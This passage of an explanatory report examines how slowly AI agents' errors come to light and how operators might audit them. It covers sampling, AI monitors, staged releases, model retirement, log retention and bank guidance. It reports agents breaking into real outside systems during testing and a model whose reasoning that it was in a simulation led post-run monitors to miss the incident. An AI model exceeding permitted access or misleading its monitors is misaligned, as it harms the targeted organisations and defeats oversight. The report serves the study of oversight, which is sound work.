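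Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic's own model Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is fairly reassuring, though it depends on the first scan flagging the right transcripts and on Claude judging them correctly.

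An agent writes part of the evidence in its own transcript, and that part may mislead the reviewer. In one of the incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation. Anthropic later tried monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was involved.

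Mythos 5's reasoning had influenced Anthropic's first account too. In July, the company called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Finding the three incidents took one day, but revising the explanation of them took more than a month.

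The known cases probably make discovery look quicker than it is. The table can include only errors that someone has found and made public, so it omits any error from January that is still hidden. OpenAI is now reviewing tests by its agents back to November 2025, and an incident from that month found in October 2026 would have taken about 11 months to discover. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further disclosure by OpenAI. Around the start of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose.

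The incidents are also a narrow sample because they happened in training and testing, often with some safeguards switched off, and several of the agents had been told to break into a supposedly fictional target. An agent that updates customer records has different tasks and makes different mistakes, which may take more or less time to come to light.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Delayed labels are also a problem for payments made by AI shopping agents. A shopper gives an agent instructions and a means of payment, and the agent chooses and buys without asking again. The shopper may object weeks later, and even then it can be hard to establish whether the agent made an error.

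A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, describes an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every preference the traveller stated, but the connection leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. If the agent books in March for a trip in July, the traveller may not see the problem until July. The traveller can argue that a usable connection was an implicit condition, and the company that provides the agent can reply that the agent followed its instructions. Even a perfect log would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about a condition that nobody wrote down.

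The bank is in a worse position to judge, since it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, so a purchase outside the shopper's instructions can look exactly like one within them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this problem in a report on a November panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks.

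In the United States, the label can also depend on how the shopper paid. Suppose an agent buys running shoes that the shopper would never have chosen. If the money comes directly from a bank account, Regulation E applies. According to Mondaq, this rule presumes that a payment is authorised once the consumer has given an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Regulation Z applies to credit cards, and its broad test of authority arguably also covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But Regulation Z lets the shopper dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

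The same mistake might therefore lead one shopper to file no dispute and another to complain about the goods. The records would not show in either case that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Businesses are even less likely to produce a label by disputing a payment. If a company and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. A company whose agent pays the wrong invoice may have to find the mistake in its own accounts.

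As with friendly fraud, a count of credit card disputes would also include purchases that the shopper regrets but in which the agent made no error. Mondaq notes that a shopper who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a problem with acceptance or delivery. The count would miss every error that the shopper did not dispute.

A second article on Mondaq distinguishes three cases: a shopper's own agent misreads its instructions, a criminal takes over an agent, or a criminal's agent poses as somebody else's. These can be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. A fraud team that labelled all three as fraud would train its model to block customers whose agents had made a mistake. It could correct the labels only if somebody had kept the shopper's instructions and could match them to the payment.

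The card networks have begun to require such records. According to the first Mondaq analysis, Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on purchases by agents. Visa requires companies that offer such agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce matching limits, and keep details of each transaction. These steps should show what the shopper approved, but they don't settle what happens if the agent stays within the recorded limits and still buys something unreasonable. According to the analysis, compliance does not prevent customers from bringing claims against the agent's provider.

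Who pays for a mistake will probably affect how many mistakes are reported. In practice, merchants bear the loss when a credit card customer wins a dispute over goods, so the company that built the agent may never hear of the problem. A New York enforcement attorney on the Clearing House panel said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a reason to look for errors, but also to contest them. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers (2026). Such a promise should encourage cardholders to report mistakes they would otherwise ignore, but some will also report purchases they merely regret.

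The Paypers also reports a warning from Chargebacks911, which sells dispute-handling systems, that the industry is introducing shopping agents without adequate arrangements for disputes. The company recommends logging what agents do throughout a purchase and sells a product that does this, so it has an interest in the warning. The legal analyses support its point that permission is hard to prove. It also predicts that fraud systems trained on human shoppers will wrongly flag more and more purchases by agents, which is plausible, but the report gives no measurements to support this.

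### How agent errors differ from card fraud

Victims of card fraud can usually get their money back by complaining, and their complaints produce most of the fraud labels that don't come from investigators. Many agent errors have no victim who both knows about the error and has a reason to report it. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered could not complain about something they hadn't noticed. An agent that gives a customer too large a refund harms its operator, but the customer is the only outsider who knows and has a reason to keep quiet.

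Card disputes also arrive in a standard form, with a date, an amount and a reason code, so a payment company can compare monthly counts. But the agent incidents reached the public through blog posts, newspaper reports and a prime minister's press conference. Operators and victims may also disagree about what counts as an error. OpenAI's review also found that its agents had retrieved survey statistics and system settings from a health reporting service in Victoria. The company says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the service's access policies. The service therefore has to determine whether the retrieval was an error.

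The missing deadline may matter most for measurement. A fraud team can treat most undisputed payments as genuine after 120 days, but there is no general date after which an operator can assume that an agent's action succeeded because nobody has complained. By the end of May, Anthropic's January incident had gone 120 days without a complaint, but the company did not discover it until August. An operator can choose its own cut-off, but it can't say what share of errors will be discovered later unless it has measured the distribution of discovery delays.

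Logs give agent operators some information that payment companies lack. Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the recorded incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. It continued in most of the reruns, so Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been luck rather than good judgement. A bank can't rerun a fraudulent purchase under slightly different conditions, but an agent's operator can use reruns to estimate how often the agent would have caused harm, even in cases where it caused none.

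Reading the logs takes work, though. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of agent activity. An investigator can often find out whether a suspicious payment was fraudulent with one call to the cardholder, but there is no equally quick way to check a long run in which any of hundreds of steps might be wrong.

Some agent errors, such as code that fails automated tests, can come to light within minutes. Others go unnoticed until somebody uses a rarely needed function or closes the quarter's accounts. The 2026 incidents concerned access to outside systems, not the quality of code or office work, so they provide no figures for how long such faults last.

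Failures that appear quickly are a poor guide to those that appear late. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's code contains 100 faults, of which tests catch 70 on the first day and users find the other 30 over the following year. The operator concludes that tests catch 70% of faults. A new version of the agent writes code with only 35 faults that tests catch, but still 30 that they miss. If the operator divides 35 by 0.70, it estimates 50 faults in total, with 15 still hidden, which is half the true number of hidden faults. The new version has fewer faults overall, but nearly half of them surface late, compared with 30% before.

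## How should fast AI agents be audited when outcomes arrive late?

The number of errors an agent makes before its operator discovers a fault is

actions per day × error rate × days until discovery

Suppose a retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as changing delivery addresses, correcting customer records and issuing refunds. It normally gets 0.1% of them wrong. An update raises the rate to 1%, and the retailer finds out 60 days later, when its accountants check the refunds. By then the agent has made 10,000 × 0.01 × 60 = 6,000 errors, 5,400 more than it would have made without the update. An employee who took 50 actions a day with the same 1% error rate would have made 30 errors in those 60 days.

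The agent makes errors no more often per action than the employee, and the retailer takes just as long to notice them. As with regret under delay, the average loss per action is the same at any volume, but the retailer has to correct all 6,000 errors. The retailer can discover errors sooner, give a faulty version less of the work, or limit the damage each error can do.

### Checking a random sample within days

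Suppose staff pick 1% of the agent's actions at random, or 100 a day, and compare each with the customer's request and the order records. They reach a verdict within two days. After five days of sampling they have picked 500 actions, and the last verdicts arrive on day seven. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding fewer than three errors is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ + 500*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁹ + 124,750*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁸

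At an error rate of 1%, the staff find three or more errors about 88% of the time. At the normal rate of 0.1%, they find that many only 1.4% of the time, so three errors are a good reason to go back to the old version. By day seven the agent has made about 700 errors. It would have made 6,000 if the retailer had waited for its accountants.

If the first sample misses the fault, a second one raises the overall chance of detection to more than 98% by day 12, after 1,200 errors. But a retailer that takes a new sample every five days should expect about one false alarm a year. The checks also require slightly more than two full-time staff, because 100 reviews a day at ten minutes each take nearly 17 hours.

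Small faults are much harder to find. If the update raises the error rate to only 0.3%, the same 500 checks detect it 19% of the time. Running 4,000 checks and raising an alarm at nine errors increases the chance of detection to 84%, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. At 100 checks a day, this takes 42 days including the wait for verdicts, and the agent makes about 1,260 errors in that time.

A quick verdict can also be wrong. A reviewer may approve a refund because it matches the order, and the accountants may later discover that the customer had already received the money by bank transfer. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors within two days, the chance of detecting the 1% fault falls from 88% to 46%. If the update causes only errors that look correct to a reviewer, the sample won't reveal the fault.

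The retailer can measure this weakness by reviewing the same sampled actions again after 60 days. The comparison shows what share of the eventual errors the quick review caught, so the retailer can adjust later results for the errors it misses. At the normal error rate, 100 checks a day include only about 36 errors a year, so this process is slow and gives only a rough estimate of the reviewers' accuracy. The estimate may also not apply to a new version of the agent, which might make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

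### Using another AI system as the reviewer

An automated reviewer could check all 10,000 actions each day. If it caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the correct actions, it would flag about 58 actions a day before the update and about 130 afterwards, so the retailer could notice the change on the first day.

OpenAI uses a similar monitor with its model GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the monitor looks for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions, and may pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do. The notes give no figures for how many misinterpretations it catches or how often it interrupts correct work.

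An automated reviewer may share the agent's mistakes, especially if both use the same model. If both take "refund the order" to include a delivery charge that the shop never refunds, the reviewer will approve every such refund. It will still flag about 58 actions a day, so the retailer will see no change in the daily count. A reviewer that reads the agent's explanation may also accept a false account, as happened when Anthropic tested monitors on transcripts of incidents involving its agents.

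The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), a US bank supervisor, warned about a similar problem long before AI agents. It advised banks to compare their models with alternative ones, and said that close agreement is evidence in a model's favour but can give a bank false comfort.

A retailer can reduce the overlap between the agent's errors and the reviewer's by using a different developer's model as the reviewer and withholding the agent's explanation. To measure the remaining overlap, people need to check a random sample of the actions the reviewer approved. If the staff spend all 100 daily checks on flagged actions, they will never see an error that both systems make. Checking 50 flagged actions and 50 approved ones would find such an error, though more slowly than 100 random checks would.

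### Test tasks with known answers

Before release, the retailer can test the new version for faults on tasks whose correct answers the retailer already knows, without sending any customer a wrong refund. With 1,000 tasks, a version with a 1% error rate makes about ten errors, and one with a 0.1% rate makes about one. If the retailer raises an alarm at four or more errors, it catches the 1% version 99% of the time and wrongly flags the 0.1% version 2% of the time.

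These figures assume that the fault affects the test tasks as often as it affects real work. Suppose the fault arises only when a customer has paid partly with a gift card. If 2% of actions involve such payments and the new version gets 45% of those actions wrong, the overall error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The agent would fail about nine of 20 gift-card tasks, but it would probably pass a test whose author did not think to include any.

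Old cases are a good source of tasks because their outcomes have had time to arrive. They are less useful if the "correct" answer is only what the company decided at the time, as Argo-Bench's simulated delivery company showed. The retailer also has to add new cases as its products and rules change.

An agent might behave differently if it can tell that a task is a test. One remedy is to mix test orders with the day's real orders, using invented customers whose refunds go to an account the retailer controls. This takes more work to set up than a list of questions, and the invented customers have to look ordinary. But the retailer can repeat the test every day, so it can also detect some faults that appear after release.

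### Limits on actions that are hard to undo

A wrong delivery address is easy to correct before the parcel leaves, but money paid to a customer may be difficult to recover, so the retailer can treat these actions differently. Suppose 500 of the agent's daily actions are refunds, averaging 40 euros, and the update misplaces the decimal point in 1% of them. Five times a day, the agent then pays an average of 4,000 euros instead of 40, which adds up to 1.2 million euros over 60 days. If every refund above 200 euros needs an employee's approval, the agent can't make any of these payments by itself.

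A limit on the daily total protects against more kinds of fault. At 25,000 euros a day, the agent can pay out at most 1.5 million euros in 60 days, even if every refund is wrong. Because the limit applies to the money, the retailer doesn't need to assume anything about how fast errors can increase. It would need such an assumption to guarantee today's error rate.

The limit can also delay refunds to genuine customers. After a product recall, refunds might reach the 25,000-euro limit by noon, and the remaining customers would have to wait. A low limit on single refunds may lead the agent, or customers who learn of it, to split large refunds into small ones. A limit on money also does not stop the agent from sending a message that reveals a customer's address, so the retailer needs separate limits on messages and deletions.

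The retailer can hold an action instead of refusing it. With a two-day hold on refunds, reviewers who discover the fault can still cancel the last ten or so wrong payments. A hold helps only if somebody checks the actions before it ends. For deletions, the retailer can hide a customer's record but keep a copy for longer than it usually takes to discover errors.

Operators can also have the agent ask for approval before each action. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on websites, always asks the user to confirm consequential actions such as completing a reservation or payment. This is practical for someone booking one trip, but an employee who approved all 500 of the retailer's refunds in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each and might soon approve them without reading them.

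There is some evidence that people prefer fewer prompts. OpenAI reported in September that more than 70% of people using its health feature let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. Letting an agent read data is a smaller decision than letting it spend money, so fewer people may be willing to waive approval for payments.

Requiring employees to approve refunds also lets the retailer measure the agent's performance quickly, by counting how many proposed refunds they reject. In 2011 the OCC advised banks to track how often staff overrode a model, since a high rate often means the model needs revision. A fall in rejections is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the employees may have stopped looking closely.

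### Releasing a new version gradually

The retailer can at first give the new version a random 5% of the work and leave the rest to the old version. If staff concentrate their 100 daily checks on the new version's 500 actions, they still have 500 verdicts after seven days, but the faulty version has made only 35 errors. Every row of the table assumes 500 checks, so the chance of detecting the fault is 88% in each.

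| Share of work given to the new version | Checks per day | Days until all verdicts arrive | Errors by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 52 | 5,200 |
| 100% | 100 | 7 | 700 |
| 100% | 500 | 3 | 300 |
| 5% | 100 | 7 | 35 |
| 5% | 500 | 3 | 15 |

The retailer chooses the release date, so it can schedule extra reviewers that week, but a fraud team can't do this for a gang's first purchases.

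Seven days is long enough to collect the quick verdicts but not to catch errors that take 60 days to surface. If the retailer keeps the new version at 5% for the full 60 days, a faulty version makes 300 errors instead of the 6,000 it would make under a full release. This is the best protection against harm that only appears with time, but it also delays the benefits of a good update. If the new version halves the error rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, leaving 95% of the work with the old version for 60 days causes 285 errors that a full release would have avoided.

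Whether to wait depends on how often updates are faulty. Over 60 days, the bad update causes 5,400 more errors than the old version in a full release and 270 more in a 5% release. Waiting therefore prevents 5,130 errors when the update is bad but leads to 285 more when it is good. If all updates were of these two kinds and the retailer had no quicker checks, waiting would reduce errors whenever more than about one update in 19 was bad. Quick reviews weaken the case for waiting because they would usually catch a fault of this size in the first week.

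The comparison between versions works best if both receive a similar mix of customers. In 2011 the OCC recommended that banks adjusting a model run a similar test, comparing both the old and new models' forecasts with what happened. With an agent, only one version can issue a given refund, so the retailer has to compare groups of customers or have the other version propose an action without carrying it out.

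OpenAI also releases models in stages, but the stages can be very short. According to OpenAI, when it introduced GPT-6 with a new interface in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, it started with paying customers and planned to start with free users the next day. A crash or a surge in complaints may show up within a day, but not an error that is found only when somebody checks the accounts. Because the stages follow subscription plans, early users may also give the model different work from later ones. A company that builds its own agent can choose a slower schedule for its customers.

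### Permission that expires

Reviews can stop without anyone deciding to end them, for instance because the reviewers are on holiday or a software change breaks the sampling. The agent then keeps its old permissions while the evidence for them gets older. To prevent this, the operator can make the permissions expire unless recent checks support them.

Deng's rule for automated fraud decisions provides one way to set the date. Permission expires when the average age of the evidence reaches

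(error limit − upper bound on past errors) / allowed daily rise

Suppose the retailer has 500 checks without an error, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.6% with 95% confidence. If the limit is 1% and the bound rises by 0.01 percentage points a day to allow for the checks' age, the permission lasts until the checks are 40 days old on average. Every new batch of clean checks extends it. If the company installs a new version, the old checks no longer count, and the agent needs new ones to regain permission.

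Once the agent's permission expires, the retailer needs another way to handle 10,000 actions a day. If each employee can handle 50 a day, it would need 200 employees. It probably doesn't have them, so managers will be tempted to extend the deadline. A more realistic arrangement is to reduce the agent's permissions in steps. The agent might first lose the right to issue refunds but continue to correct addresses. Alternatively, the retailer might return to an older version with recent evidence, if that version is still available.

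### When a version retires before its outcomes arrive

Auditors can usefully divide the evidence at the release date of each new version of the agent. Any guarantee based on past evidence must assume some limit on change, and that limit is easier to defend for a period when the agent stayed the same. Even then, the error rate can change because customers discover that a certain wording gets them a refund, or because the shop changes its returns policy.

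An operator that relies on another company's model may not know when that model changes. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant soon after its release without renaming it. In ChatGPT, users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it arrived, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. On one subscription plan, ChatGPT also switches to an older model when a user reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. The operator therefore needs to record the exact model and settings for every action, and any changes it makes to the agent's instructions and tools.

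A model version can be available for less than six months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, judging by a company post reproduced in TechRadar's *'We love you, and we want you to win'* (2026). It planned to remove the model from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex 174 days later, on 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. By the end of October, OpenAI listed GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 models for ChatGPT but not GPT-5.5, which is consistent with the plan.

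The table applies different delays to those 174 days, assuming that an agent used GPT-5.5 for the same number of actions every day and that, for each delay, every outcome took that long to arrive. The first month runs from 23 April to 22 May.

| Delay before an outcome arrives | First month's outcomes complete | Days left before retirement | Actions still without an outcome at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
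| 30 days | 21 June | 115 | 17% |
| 60 days | 21 July | 85 | 34% |
| 90 days | 20 August | 55 | 52% |
| 120 days | 19 September | 25 | 69% |
| 180 days | 18 November | None | 100% |

If outcomes arrive after 60 days, the operator has nearly three months to act on the first month's results before the model is replaced. A 120-day delay leaves less than four weeks, when the operator is probably already preparing to use the replacement. If outcomes take six months, the model will have been replaced before the first one arrives. Anthropic's January incident took at least six months to come to light.

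The problem is less severe for companies that use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build it into their own software. Business Today reported that GPT-5.5 would remain available in the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the GPT-5.1 models also stayed in the API when they were retired from ChatGPT on 11 March. A company using the API can keep its old version while it tests the new one, and can rerun old cases to investigate an error. An employee with an ordinary subscription has to change models when OpenAI retires the old one.

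A model's retirement schedule may leave little time to test a replacement. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, according to The Decoder. If outcomes took 60 days to arrive, only the 90-day notice would leave time for a trial, which could run for at most 30 days.

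Late outcomes are still worth collecting after a version is retired. The retailer needs them to correct the customer records that the old version damaged, and can use them to measure how many errors its quick reviews missed. If the reviewers missed half of GPT-5.5's errors, the retailer should treat their verdicts on the next model with some suspicion. They may miss a different share of the new model's errors, since it can make different kinds, but over several versions the retailer would learn how much that share varies.

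### How long European law requires companies to keep logs

Finding old errors depends on a record of what the agent did. The European Union's AI Act requires such records for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

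These duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review (2026) reports that it postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. The logging duty begins on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only handles a shop's refunds may well fall outside both groups.

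Six months is longer than the usual 120-day limit for opening a chargeback, but shorter than many disputes. Suppose an AI shopping agent bought the 180-euro headphones on 1 March, and its provider kept the log of the shopper's instructions for exactly six months. The provider could delete the log on 1 September, but a dispute that used every time limit would last until at least 22 September.

| Event | Time after the agent's action | Would a six-month log still exist? |
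|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for a fraud chargeback | 120 days | Yes |
| Visa dispute, collaboration route, all time limits used | 198 days | No |
| Mastercard dispute, all time limits used | 230 days | No |
| Latest dispute over some pre-orders and trips | 540 days | No |
| Discovery of Anthropic's January incident | 6 to 8 months | Probably not |

The first four rows use the chargeback time limits given earlier. Six months is only the minimum retention period, and a provider whose agent makes payments could hardly call it "appropriate to the intended purpose" if disputes regularly last longer. Under the EU AI Act, financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Privacy law may limit how long logs can be kept, since they can contain customers' names, messages and purchases.

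A company that can't keep everything could keep a random sample for longer. If the retailer keeps full logs of only its 100 sampled actions a day for two years, it will have 73,000 logs instead of 7.3 million. That is enough to study how long errors take to surface, but not to settle a particular customer's dispute. For refunds and purchases, it could also keep a brief record of the instruction, model version and amount until the dispute deadline passes.

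A log also doesn't contain the outcome. If the accountants discover a double refund in May, they have to find the action from March that caused it. The retailer can make this possible by giving each action a reference number and attaching the same number to the payment.

Articles 72 and 73 of the Act set separate duties to monitor systems after they go on sale and to report serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in one group of regulated products. If its dates are right, those providers had to start monitoring two years before the Act requires them to keep logs. The 2026 date is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a tracker's summary of a recent and complicated amendment.

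A duty to report incidents can't reveal an error that nobody has noticed. Monitoring could uncover such errors sooner, but its value depends on whether the provider waits for complaints or searches for errors, for example with random reviews and repeated test tasks.

### What US bank supervisors say about late outcomes

American bank supervisors addressed slow outcomes in their 2011 guidance on models. Some bank models forecast losses several years ahead, so fully comparing the forecasts with actual losses takes just as long. The OCC told banks to make that comparison anyway, and to add "early warning" measures that begin very shortly after a model's introduction. It said these measures should supplement the full comparison, not replace it. It is sensible to treat early assessments of agents the same way.

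The 2011 guidance also called for banks to review every model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. An agent's model could be introduced and retired between two annual reviews. GPT-5.5, for example, was introduced and retired in ChatGPT within 174 days. Banks that followed the guidance would still have had to examine a replacement model, because material changes to a model also required validation.

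The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, along with a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and older OCC material on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

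The new guidance keeps ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, but its sections on them drop the passage about early-warning measures. It says that a bank's approach to outcomes analysis depends partly on the available data. It also drops the yearly minimum for reviews, and their timing now depends on factors that include how often a model changes and what data exist. A bank could therefore review a model with slow outcomes more often, or it could wait.

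Banks also face less pressure to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to comply with it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

The supervisors exclude generative and agentic AI from their guidance because they consider these systems new and rapidly evolving. They expect banks to determine the controls for such systems through their general risk management. A large bank that uses a conventional fraud model and an AI agent for refunds can therefore apply the guidance on outcomes analysis to the fraud model, but has to work out for itself how to check the agent.
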